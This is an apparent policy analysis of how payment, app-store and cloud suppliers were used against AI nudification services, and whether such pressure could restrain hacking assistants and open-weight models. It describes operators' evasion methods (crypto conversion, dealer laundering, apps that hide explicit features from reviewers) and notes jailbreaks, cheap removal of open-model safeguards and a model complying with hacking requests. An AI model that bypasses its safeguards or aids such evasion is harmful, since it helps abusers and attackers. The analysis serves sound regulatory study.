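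In *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research charity, reported finding 181 sites in March 2026 that could make sexual images from a photo of a real person. Together they had about 40 million unique visitors a month. The count leaves out sites that ordinary searches don't find, but it includes some general image editors and face-swap tools that lacked safeguards.

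*AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Mantzarlis, 2025), an investigation for the publication Indicator, made an early estimate that 85 such sites together earned up to $36 million a year, an average of at most about $420,000 each. The biggest sites could probably afford accounts at several banks, as the illegal pharmacies did, but most probably could not.

Well-known companies provided services to most of these sites. Mantzarlis found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery to 62 of the 85, and that 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. In 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 104 of the 181 sites it examined used Cloudflare and 28 more used Vercel, another delivery and hosting company. The registrar Namecheap had sold 65 of the web addresses. The institute had no evidence that these companies knew what the sites did.

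One decision by Cloudflare could therefore disrupt more than half of the market. But most of the sites use standard software that operators can quickly set up again elsewhere, and the forum Kiwi Farms found a Russian replacement almost immediately after Cloudflare dropped it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue therefore thinks suppliers would have to act together and keep acting.

Some operators also run more than one site. The institute studied 28 busy sites closely and found at least 12 groups of web addresses with identical site icons, a sign of common ownership. Nine addresses led to the same server. An operator with several sites loses little when one closes.

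Company registrations show that operators split their businesses between countries. One of the busiest sites is registered in England, with a residential address in Norwich, and in Belize, while its terms of service specify Estonian law. One company collects the customers' money and another provides the service. This makes the provider harder to sue, but British authorities can reach a company that collects payments in England.

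### How the sites collect money

Of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues studied, 17 accepted cryptocurrency and five accepted nothing else. Eight offered PayPal, seven took cards and three took Apple Wallet. Four gave customers a discount of 10 to 20 percent for paying in cryptocurrency. Discounts that large suggest that ordinary payments were expensive or unreliable for these sellers.

By 2026 many sites looked more like ordinary shops. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found the payment company Square's name on 39 of the 181 sites, Stripe's on at least 25 and PayPal's on 20, and some sites also showed Visa or Mastercard logos. The institute did not test whether these payment methods worked. On the busy sites it examined more closely, card buttons often led to a company that sells cryptocurrency. That company charges the customer's card, buys coins and passes them to the site, so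 the customer's bank sees only a payment for cryptocurrency.

Few vDOS customers were willing to switch to Bitcoin, but a button that converts a card payment into cryptocurrency lets customers pay without learning anything new. It also adds an intermediary that depends on card payments. Mantzarlis found that some sites took card payments through Coinbase, Mercuryo, PayPal or Telegram, either directly or through a go-between called Luxury Fintech. An order against the few companies that convert the money might therefore be more effective than an order against each site's bank.

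Another site, with over a million visitors a month, avoids payment companies' checks by using "dealers" it recruited through a public Google form. Customers pay a dealer through a personal account on Venmo, Cash App, Zelle or Revolut, and the dealer forwards the money, presumably after taking a share. The site promised dealers $1,000 to $5,000 a month. This resembles transaction laundering, but it uses private individuals instead of shell companies, so a bank sees only one person sending money to another.

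Sites also pay people to bring them customers. Eight of the 20 sites in 2024 offered these affiliates a share of revenue, and the published shares ranged from 25 to 50 percent. One site in the 2026 survey claimed to have paid out over $2.6 million at rates of up to 40 percent. If that is true, the affiliates' customers had spent at least $6.5 million. The site pays weekly in USDT, Tether's stablecoin. Someone who joined the scheme could learn the sending address, and Tether could then freeze the tokens there.

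In 2024, five of the 20 sites also rented their image models to other sellers for $20 to $299 a month. A reseller needs only a website and a way to take payment. Closing one site leaves the shared model available to the others, so the company that hosts the model is a more useful target.

### Lawsuits and letters in 2024 and 2025

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 of the most popular sites in 2024. He did not sue the sites' suppliers. According to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026), the sites had attracted 200 million visits in the first half of 2024, or about 33 million a month. Mantzarlis reported a year after the suit that lawsuits, regulation and platform rules had closed some sites but that the market had adapted. The ten busiest sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found had about 54 million visits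 a month in the winter of 2025–26. The two lists differ, and the methods may too, but the comparison gives no sign that the market is shrinking.

In June 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued an advertiser, Joy Timeline HK Limited, the Hong Kong company it blamed for a group of nudification apps called CrushAI. More than 8,000 adverts for CrushAI had appeared on Meta's platforms in two weeks. Bellingcat's *Meta's Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025) then identified two more companies, one in Hong Kong and one in Wuhan, that appeared to be linked to the same apps. Suing one company does little to stop the adverts if the business can place them through another.

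Meta also promised better technology for detecting adverts for nudification services. According to Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, it still ran at least 11,336 of them from February 2026, many from advertisers it could easily have recognised as repeat offenders. It eventually removed about 86 percent, but by then the adverts had reached millions of people.

In August 2025 a coalition of 47 state and territory attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple. The coalition asked each company to describe how it found and cut off sellers of fake intimate images and the tools for making them, and to commit to doing more (State Attorneys General, 2025). The letter included no deadline or threat of a penalty. The National Association of Attorneys General announced that the coalition had also written to Google, Microsoft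 and Yahoo about their search engines.

Five of the six payment companies did not immediately comment, according to Payments Dive. Mastercard replied that it had "zero tolerance" for unlawful activity and investigated cases it learned of. That approach relies on complaints, whereas the attorneys general wanted the companies to look for sellers themselves.

The letter's effect is unclear. The spring 2026 survey found payment companies' names on dozens of sites, which could mean that little had changed. It also found evidence that card buttons led to cryptocurrency sellers, which could mean that the card companies had already driven some sites away. But Gibson and colleagues had found heavy use of cryptocurrency a year before the letter. Search engines still supplied about a quarter of visits to the ten busiest sites.

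Australia's online-safety regulator, eSafety, got a clearer result by acting against a provider directly. In September 2025 it formally warned a company based in Britain that ran some of the most visited nudification sites, which people had used to make sexual images of Australian schoolchildren. The sites had been receiving about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. In November eSafety announced that the company had blocked Australian visitors. No supplier had to act, but the company kept its business elsewhere, and anyone with a VPN could presumably still use the sites. A company with British directors also had more to fear from a regulator than ClothOff's alleged operators in Minsk do.

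### App stores that host the product and collect the money

Nudification tools also reach people through phone apps, where one company controls much more of the sale. When someone buys credits inside an iPhone app, Apple charges the customer's card, keeps a commission of up to 30 percent and pays the rest to the developer. Google's store works much the same way on Android phones. Each store also reviews the app, lists it in search results and delivers it to the phone.

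The customer's bank sees a payment to Apple or Google but cannot tell what the customer bought, so a payment block at the bank does not work against a nudification app. The app store knows which app made each sale and can stop new downloads and sales together. An app that loses Apple's approval usually has to send its iPhone customers to a website, whereas a website can look for another acquiring bank if it loses its current one.

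The stores also collect money for services they don't host. Telegram sells an in-app currency called Stars through both stores, and customers can spend it on nudification bots inside Telegram. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found at least 36 such bots, and at least four of the 28 websites it studied closely also accepted Stars. Apple or Google sees someone buying Stars from Telegram, much as a bank sees someone loading a digital wallet. Telegram knows what the Stars paid for, so it would be better to order Telegram to stop the payments.

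Apple's and Google's app stores both prohibit nudification apps. The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, tested how well they enforced that rule three times in 2026. Its staff searched the stores, uploaded AI-generated photos of women who do not exist, and recorded which apps would undress them. *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* reported the first results in January, and *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* reported the second in April. For *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids*, published in October, the staff used accounts registered to a 13-year-old boy.

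| | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the testers searched for | "Nudify", "undress" and similar, plus a list from the broadcaster CNBC | Seven terms, top 10 results for each | 14 terms, top 15 results for each |
| Apps that could undress a woman | 55 on Google, 47 on Apple | 20 on Google, 18 on Apple | 135 in total |
| Downloads | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
| Revenue | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |
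| Apps removed afterwards | Google 31, Apple 27 or 28 | Google 7, Apple 15 | Both removed some |

The rows show that the stores removed apps after somebody gave them a list, and that a new search a few months later found more. They do not show a trend, because the testers searched differently each time. Sometimes only one store acted. After the January report, Android Authority's *Google and Apple hosted dozens of AI "nudify" apps despite platform policies* found that the apps DreamFace and Collart were gone from Apple's store but still available in Google's.

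Some developers changed their apps to avoid removal. In January DreamFace turned a photo of a clothed woman into a video of her dancing topless, and RemakeFace put a clothed woman's face on a topless body. By April neither would produce nudity, although both still made bikini images. Threatening removal seems to work better on an app with millions of ordinary users than on a site that sells only nudification, because the app's developer has a lawful business to protect.

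The April tests also found an app that sent photos to a model run by xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, and returned a topless image, even though Grok's own app refused similar requests. The app's developer, in Tokyo, said he had not known that Grok could produce such content and tightened the settings. A model provider can refuse these requests for every app that uses its model, which no app store or bank can do.

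### San Francisco's letters to Apple and Google

In July 2026 Chiu sent Apple and Google formal demands to remove 13 apps, eight from Apple's store and five from Google's. Most were marketed as face-swapping tools. He accused the companies of aiding the sale of illegal images by hosting the apps, processing their payments and keeping part of the money. He also wanted the companies to stop processing payments for the developers and to check regularly for replacement apps.

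California's rules on suppliers of deepfake services gave these letters a force that the attorneys general's request lacked. The companies had 28 days to explain how they would comply, or face possible penalties of at least $25,000 per violation. The Indian Express' *AI 'nudify' apps spark legal action against Apple, Google in US* reports that the letters also described the companies as having been on notice for nearly a year, which would fit the date of the attorneys general's request. If a court accepted that argument, even a polite request could later help prove what a company knew.

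Google removed all five apps and said it had suspended hundreds of others with similar features. Apple removed three, began closing their developers' accounts and told four other developers to fix their apps or have them removed. The threat of penalties led the stores to act within days on most of the named apps, but they had also responded quickly to the January report, when no government had threatened them.

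The July letters did not keep similar apps out of the stores. By October both stores blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", but the Tech Transparency Project found its 135 apps using terms that still worked, such as "face swap" and "AI video generator". The teenage accounts could download dozens of them even with parental controls on, because the stores rely on developers' own descriptions when they set age ratings. Apps that the companies then removed kept working on the test phones. Removal stops new downloads, but existing users can keep using an app unless the developer's server also goes offline.

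### Apps that hide what they do

Some developers disguise their apps to pass the stores' checks. In November 2026 the magazine WIRED and AI Forensics, a European non-profit, described a network of more than 400 connected apps and web addresses that posed as pet-photo editors, language tutors and workout coaches. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the researcher's explanation. On installation, the app sent a server information on where the user had come from, the phone's language and a number that identified the device. The server then determined whether the user saw the harmless version or one that made explicit images, including scenes of rape.

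One trigger seems to have been installing the app after tapping its advert on Facebook or Instagram. An app store employee who downloaded the app directly would see only the pet photos. Sellers of counterfeit goods similarly try to recognise test buyers, but a server can do this automatically for every visitor.

The number 400 covers everything in the network, and far fewer apps were on sale at any one time. In September AI Forensics found 27 on Google Play and 21 in Apple's store, according to *Apple ve Google'ı Kandıran Deepfake Uygulama Ağı Ortaya Çıktı*, a report on the Turkish technology site Tamindir. The Google Play apps had about 352,000 downloads. But the operators could replace apps quickly. International Business Times' *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake Tools* reported that at one point they registered about 30 new websites for apps every week.

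Google had removed most of the apps before WIRED contacted it, and Apple removed 19 afterwards. Meta acted against 11,600 advertising accounts. The researchers linked the network to Keling Technology, a company registered in Hong Kong. According to ETV Bharat's *Over 400 Hidden DeepFake Apps Bypass Apple And Google Safety Checks* (2026), Meta had already banned Keling from advertising in 2025. The ban evidently didn't stop the network's adverts, and Tamindir reported that similar ones kept appearing after Meta's latest action.

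Apple tightened its rules on 16 October, before WIRED published, to target apps that hide their purpose during review. It said it had suspended tens of thousands of apps for doing this in the past year. Tsai, who develops Mac software, doubts that the new wording will help, because Apple had already banned the practice and can catch it only after approval. Tsai also quotes Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run Apple's review team, on an AI photo developer who lost an account after a notice that cited no app, date or screenshot. Stores that cannot see hidden features may punish developers on weak evidence.

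### What the $3.9 billion counts

The October figure of $3.9 billion is the analytics company AppMagic's estimate of the total revenue of the 135 nudification apps. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026), a campaigner's article, wrongly gives it as the revenue that the two companies made from such apps. At a commission of up to 30 percent, their share would be at most about $1.2 billion.

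Even the apps' own revenue comes from much more than fake nudes. The October search terms included "AI photo editor", "AI try on" and "AI kiss", which lead to general-purpose apps, and the 135 apps averaged about 41 million downloads each. The $3.9 billion estimate includes a subscription bought to restore a wedding photo if the same app can also make fake nudes. The estimate was also about 30 times April's, a rise far too large to come from six months of growth in nudification alone.

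Nobody has published an estimate of how much of this revenue came from making sexual images. beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026), which reposts an Indicator article, puts the revenue of the top ten face-swap apps of this kind in Apple's store at about $186,000 in a month. That would be about $2.2 million a year, but it covers only ten apps and includes harmless uses. The estimate of up to $36 million a year for 85 websites is probably a better guide to services that sell mainly fake nudes.

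The same mixture of uses makes enforcement difficult. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swap apps and found that 109 could make fake nudes, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*. Another 16 refused some attempts but not others. TechSpot reports that none openly advertised itself as a nudification app. A ban on tools meant for making fake nudes might therefore miss nearly all of them, while a ban on every app that can make one would cover most of the face-swap apps tested. Requiring safeguards, as the EU does, is a middle course, but someone has to test each app and retest it after every update.

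### Civitai changed its rules

Two other sites lost an important supplier in May 2025. One was Civitai, a marketplace where people share image models. These include small add-on files, called LoRAs, that teach a general image model to reproduce one person's face or body. Making one takes a handful of photos. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that people often used Civitai to share models of real people, overwhelmingly women.

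Civitai's card processor stopped serving it, and the site turned to cryptocurrency payments. In the same period, it stopped hosting models of real people. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) attributes Civitai's policy changes to its expectation of more scrutiny as the Take It Down Act approached. Losing card payments may also have contributed, but the two causes can't be separated because they occurred at about the same time.

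Civitai is the clearest case here of a site that stayed open and gave up the harmful part of its business. It could do so because most of its models did not depict real people. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of the communities that make these images, describes former Civitai users moving to file-sharing services and private models. In July 2025 someone on the message board 4chan complained that people now had to make their own celebrity models, and that models of two particular women could not be found. The change made the images harder to produce for people who relied on ready-made files, at least for a while.

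### MrDeepfakes closed, but the activity grew

MrDeepfakes was a forum and video site for fake pornography of real people, mostly celebrities. It started in 2018, a week after Reddit banned a similar community. It closed on 5 May 2025, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service. The House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act one week earlier. Nobody has confirmed which supplier withdrew or whether the new law was the reason.

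Losing one supplier was enough to close that site. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also tracked three other forums, 4chan and two pornography sites they call Website A and Website B, from November 2024 to September 2025. They compared each forum's section for AI-generated or fake images with a weighted mix of its other pornographic sections, chosen to match the fake-image section's weekly activity before the end of April 2025. After that, they used the mix to estimate what would have happened without the closure and the law.

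| Section | Extra posts per week | Extra new contributors per week | Unlikely to be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | 737 | 111 | Yes |
| Website B, AI-generated | 103 | 11 | Yes |
| Website B, fakes | 17 | – | No |
| Website B, celebrities | 65 fewer | – | No |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 | – | Probably |

To check whether the results could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for every other section as if it had been the one affected. 4chan had so few sections that even the strongest possible result would occur by chance one time in ten. The researchers also read 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section and found that 86 percent were requests for fake sexual images, mostly of private people such as girlfriends and classmates. The rise there suggests more demand, while the rise on Websites A and B suggests more supply. *It's Too Soon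 To Tell* (Cuevas, 2026) concludes that supply and demand both grew during 2025 even though publishing such images had become a federal crime.

The study is good evidence that the closure did not shrink the whole market, but weaker evidence that the closure made the other forums grow. The rise on Website A began in mid-March, weeks before the House vote and the closure. 4chan was offline for part of April and was still recovering when the measurement began. The study also treats the law and the closure as one event because they happened a week apart.

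People who moved from MrDeepfakes can explain only part of the increase. An earlier study counted 48,734 posts there over several years, an average of fewer than 200 a week, while Website A alone gained more than 700 a week. Cuevas suggests that publicity about the law may have brought in newcomers, or that some people came from Civitai. Better and cheaper image tools are another likely cause. Comparing the fake-image sections with ordinary pornography cannot rule this out, because new AI tools would increase the number of fakes much more than the number of ordinary videos. Some of the growth would then have happened even if MrDeepfakes had stayed online, and its closure could have slightly reduced the total without the reduction being visible in these figures.

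## Whether the method would restrict more dangerous AI services

A nudification site does harm roughly in proportion to its number of customers, so a payment block that drives away half of them is worth having. Some AI services could do serious harm with far fewer users. A model that can break into bank networks is dangerous even if only one competent criminal uses it, and that criminal is less likely than a casual customer to give up when a card payment fails.

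Four cases cover most of what a government might want to stop:

| Service | Does it need customers' money? | Does it need a cloud company that the law can reach? | Can users run it themselves? | How few users could do serious harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid hacking assistant sold to criminals | Yes, but it may take only cryptocurrency | No, a small service can use any host | Increasingly, with free tools | Possibly one |
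| Foreign company's powerful model, sold without required safeguards | Yes, unless a government or investors cover its losses | Only to sell through local clouds | Only if the company publishes the model | Depends on the model; possibly one |
| Free open-weight model | No | Only for users who rent chips | Yes, with enough chips | Depends on the model; possibly one |
| State-backed service on its own hardware | No | No | They don't need to | One team working for the state |

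### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that a hacking assistant has 10,000 customers who each pay $20 a month. All the figures for this service are invented. Its monthly profit is

profit = N × r × (p − c) − F

where N is the number of customers before a block, r is the share of them who stay, p is the price, c is the cost of computing per customer, and F is the fixed cost, such as staff. With c at $8 and F at $30,000, the service makes 10,000 × $12 − $30,000 = $90,000 a month if everyone stays.

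A payment block lowers r. Traffic to popular cigarette sites fell 3.5-fold after the card companies dropped them, so one guess for r is 1/3.5, or about 29 percent. The attack service vDOS lost about half its revenue, which suggests a milder guess of 50 percent. Pressure on cloud companies raises c, because the service has to move to a more expensive host. If c rises to $11, the monthly results are:

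| Share of customers who stay | Computing costs $8 per customer | Computing costs $11 per customer |
|---|---|---|
| All | $90,000 | $60,000 |
| Half | $30,000 | $15,000 |
| 1/3.5 | about $4,300 | a loss of about $4,300 |

The higher hosting cost alone leaves the service with two-thirds of its profit. Losing customers does much more damage, and the two measures together put the service out of business. After the larger fall, it has about 2,860 customers, which is more than the 2,500 it needs to break even when computing costs $8 per customer but fewer than the 3,333 it needs at $11. Higher payment fees could have the same effect as higher hosting costs. If the service had to pay a specialist processor 10 percent instead of 2 percent, the extra $1.60 per customer would use up the $4,300 profit left after the larger fall when computing costs $8.

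These results are fragile, though. The service could break even again by raising its price to $21.50, if no more customers left. Someone working alone, with fixed costs of perhaps $10,000, would still make about $16,000 a month in the worst case in the table. Computing is also getting cheaper. If computing cost $1 per customer, the same proportional rise in hosting costs would add less than 40 cents.

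### A paid hacking assistant

Criminals have sold AI assistants since at least 2023. *Malla* (2024), a study of illegal services built on language models, found prices of $5 to $199 a month. The cheaper services often relied on a jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses an existing model's safeguards, while the more expensive ones tended to use a model trained further for the purpose. The researchers traced a Bitcoin address and an Ethereum address belonging to WormGPT, a service active from July to September 2023.

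A card block would have little effect on a seller that already collects cryptocurrency from customers who know how to use it. The 3.5-fold fall is therefore probably too optimistic an estimate here, since smokers could buy from a nearby shop and had never needed Bitcoin. Exchanges could refuse transfers to addresses like WormGPT's, but the seller could create new ones. A service that depends on jailbreaking another company's model is more vulnerable to that company closing its account than to a payment block.

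In late 2026 many attackers work without such a packaged service. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a post by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes attacks seen since September in which criminals used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct an AI model through the steps of breaking into a network. Security testers originally built these frameworks to check defences. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency blamed the rise largely on the wide availability of these frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets software send requests to a model, and illegal resellers sell that access without permission.

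UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* notes that anyone can download Artex and Cairn, two of the best-known frameworks, for free. An attacker who pairs Artex with an open-weight model has no seller for a bank to cut off. If the attacker buys access to a model from a reseller, a bank could cut off the reseller, but the reseller also depends on the company whose model it resells. That company can see the requests and look for accounts with suspicious traffic, so it is probably a better target for a legal duty than the reseller's bank.

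Hosting companies could also act. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security company Infrawatch found 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 machines. An outside company can evidently find many of these machines, so it could send a list to their hosts. But the frameworks have lawful uses, and the count does not separate criminals from security testers. A host would have to ask each customer to explain their use, and some of the criminals would move to a host that does not ask.

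### A foreign company's model without the required safeguards

Some countries may require powerful models to pass safety tests before anyone can sell them there. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes this for the United States. Every sufficiently capable model, American or foreign, would need to pass tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, and the government could withdraw a model that later failed. The article leaves open how the government would keep out a foreign company that refused to take part.

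Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that in tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. Comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

Duties on cloud companies should work better here than in any other case, because most paying customers are businesses that would stop using an unlawful model. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen model in its customer service. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* quotes Airbnb as saying that its few Chinese models are open-source and run only through approved providers based in the United States. An order to those providers would end that use quickly, although Airbnb could look for a provider abroad if the law bound hosts but not their customers.

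A cloud company would need the government to tell it which models are banned, because few cloud companies test the models they host. Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have specifically tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, and under its current documentation customers are responsible for evaluating models that Microsoft does not sell directly. An order naming a model that had failed a published test would therefore suit cloud companies better than a general duty to refuse unsafe models.

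Some contracts would help regulators find the hosts. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K3, a model that scored near the top of industry benchmarks. Its licence requires companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Regulators could ask the large American providers for these agreements, but they would have to find smaller hosts in other ways because those hosts don't need one.

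Payment blocks matter more for individuals and small firms that buy access directly from the foreign company, but one country's block might not hurt the company much. In the invented example, suppose that only a tenth of the 10,000 customers live in the country that imposes the block, and that five in seven of them leave. Profit falls from $90,000 to about $81,000. The company might leave that country to avoid the trouble. The ban would then have succeeded there, but the company would have no financial need to add safeguards for customers elsewhere.

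Some of these companies can also afford to lose money. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, found that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. The committees' chairmen want American businesses to use fewer Chinese models, which gives them a reason to stress state support. But if they are right, cutting a developer's income would have a smaller effect than the formula suggests, because state support would pay part of F.

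### A free open-weight model

If a model is free, p drops out of the formula, because the developer earns nothing from downloads and there are no payments to block. The method could then restrict the model only if users need a company that the law can reach in order to run it, which depends on the model's size.

A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training, and a computer has to hold them in memory to run it. In a common compressed format each parameter takes one byte, so a model with 552 billion parameters needs about 552 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, which gives these rough minimums:

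| Model | Parameters | H100 chips needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 284 billion | 4 |

*Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips* (The Standard, 2026) gives the sizes of the V4 models, and *IPO-Bound DeepSeek Launches V4.1-Flash As Smallest Model In New AI Architecture* (NDTV Profit) gives the size of V4.1-Flash. Users also need some memory for the text the model is working on, but compressing the model further can roughly halve the number of chips, though it reduces quality somewhat.

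Few people own 35 such chips, so most people who want to use Kimi K3 have to rent them or pay a company that has rented them. Duties on cloud companies could therefore reach many users of the largest open models. But a criminal group could rent 35 chips without attracting attention, since the American rule on renting to Chinese companies starts at about 750. Cloud companies cannot normally see which model a customer is running, and workload classification can't tell a banned model from a lawful one of similar size, so the companies would have to rely on customers' declarations. The smaller models in the table fit on a single server, which a business can buy instead of renting one.

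Removing the model from download sites would help only briefly. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out that a prohibition cannot recall copies people already have. The House committees add that people can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Tracing these versions is much harder than finding the Chinese telecoms equipment that Congress paid $5 billion to remove from American networks.

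Safeguards can also be removed after a model's weights are published. According to the House committees, removing them from the newest open-weight model by the Chinese company Zhipu costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Even if Zhipu had built in all legally required safeguards, someone could remove them and publish the modified model.

The developer's own government may have more control over future models than a foreign regulator does. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Such restrictions could stop a developer from publishing its next model, but they would not affect Kimi K3, which anyone has been able to download since 27 July.

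### A state-backed service on its own hardware

A government-funded service can do without foreign customers and, once it has enough chips, without foreign clouds. DeepSeek has come closest to showing this is possible. In December 2026 it released the software it uses to run its models on Huawei's Ascend chips. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code for Huawei's Ascend*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle large-scale user traffic for V4.1-Flash.

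DeepSeek also reported that each of the chips brings in 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices. That is about $12,700 a month if the chip is always busy. DeepSeek has an interest in making the figure look good, since it is preparing to sell shares in Shanghai. But the figure suggests that the service can cover at least some of its costs from paying customers, many of whom are in China and out of reach of any American or European payment block.

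DeepSeek has shown that a large AI service can run on Chinese chips. It is a commercial company, and there is no evidence that it would serve foreign criminals on a government's behalf. But a state that wanted an AI system for its own hackers would need far less computing capacity than DeepSeek and would have no customers to lose.

Chips are still a constraint. In April 2026 The Standard reported that large Chinese internet companies were scrambling for Huawei's chips and that DeepSeek expected limited supply until production grew. The chip they wanted, the 950PR, outperformed the best Nvidia chip that the United States had let China buy but trailed Nvidia's H200. Restricting chips can therefore make a state-backed service smaller and more expensive, which restricting its payments or hosting probably cannot do.

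Chinese AI services are more exposed to restriction when they serve foreigners, because this often involves equipment abroad. Tencent launched DeepSeek V4 from servers in China and also from a gateway in Singapore for users in other countries. If the Singapore servers use American chips, the Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 could apply. According to the National Law Review, the rule counts the computing power of linked data centres together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting the work between buildings. The Vanguard USA reports that the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies. For other services, the rule depends on the location of the customer's headquarters and the amount of computing power, so a harmless Chinese translation service would face the same restriction as a dangerous service.

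### Why cost and delay still help

The strongest evidence for partial measures is what AI contributes to attacks today. Martin reports that the NCSC found no new weaknesses behind the recent wave. The attackers gained speed, persistence and lower costs, and ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks. If low cost is the main attraction, higher costs should put some attackers off. In May 2025 the NCSC had predicted that most threat groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models instead of building their own, so most attackers depend on models that others supply.

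Delay can also be useful, although it may be short. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that in July 2026 British and American government testers judged Kimi K3's hacking ability to be significantly below that of other frontier models. Two months later, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which its American maker had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A measure that kept people from using Mythos Preview would thus have given organisations about five months before a free model could do similar work. They could have used that time to close the weaknesses that the NCSC describes, but many had left them open for years.

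Checks on cloud customers also create records that help police trace an attacker who rents chips, but not one who runs a model at home.

### Why a partial block fails where one user is enough

A second invented calculation shows how much depends on the number of dangerous users. Suppose that each user of a service has the same small chance, q, of carrying out a catastrophic attack in a given year, independently of the others. If n people use the service, the chance of at least one attack is

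1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each of 10,000 users has a one in 10,000 chance of carrying out an attack, the chance of at least one attack is 63 percent. A block that cuts the number of users by a factor of 3.5 lowers that to 25 percent. If each user's chance is one in 1,000, an attack is almost certain without the block and still 94 percent likely with it. With several dangerous users in every thousand, the block would be nearly worthless.

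The calculation favors the block because it assumes that dangerous users leave as readily as everyone else. Someone planning an attack has a stronger reason to find another way to pay, rent chips abroad or download a free model. If all the dangerous users stay, the block removes thousands of harmless customers without changing the chance of an attack.

According to the House committees, hackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October 2026. Public reports blamed a single attacker who used a free Chinese hacking framework with a DeepSeek model. Bank regulators in Seoul could have ordered every Korean card company to refuse payments to DeepSeek, but that would not have stopped someone who had downloaded the model.

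*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, applies this reasoning to models that could cause a catastrophe. Its plan relies on monitoring the chips used for training and lets people keep using today's models, which it does not consider catastrophically dangerous. Once a model that dangerous existed, governments would also have to monitor its use, including on any small group of chips able to run it. The paper concludes that this might be prohibitively difficult and that not training the model would be far less burdensome.

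This objection is convincing for open-weight models with catastrophic abilities, because people can use them without an intermediary. It is weaker for closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. Unless a closed model is stolen, people can use it only through the developer or a reseller, so a few companies can cut off a user everywhere. Duties on cloud companies are therefore most useful before a dangerous model's weights are published, while its developer still needs tens of thousands of chips to train it.

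### Proposals for duties on advanced AI

Nobody appears to have published a proposal that would specifically require banks or card networks to cut off advanced AI services. Proposals for cloud companies are easier to find. The one closest to a ban is in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, which suggests using the US Commerce Department's powers over foreign technology in American supply chains. The department could forbid American companies to host Chinese models or to send requests to model services in China.

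The article cites two precedents. In June 2024 the department banned the products of one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, because Russian law could compel it to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it banned a whole category, connected-car technology from companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. Cloud companies could easily follow a ban on a named developer such as Moonshot. A ban on a category would need test results to define it, so the article recommends public testing first.

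Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes a similar measure, a draft executive order from 2025 that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. The order would probably have worked as a ban, since no host can promise that a model has no hidden flaw. Officials who opposed regulation stopped it, along with several related plans. Interest revived after the release of Kimi K3, but the White House's AI framework disclaims any restriction on open models once they are released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). By mid-November the administration was considering only whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

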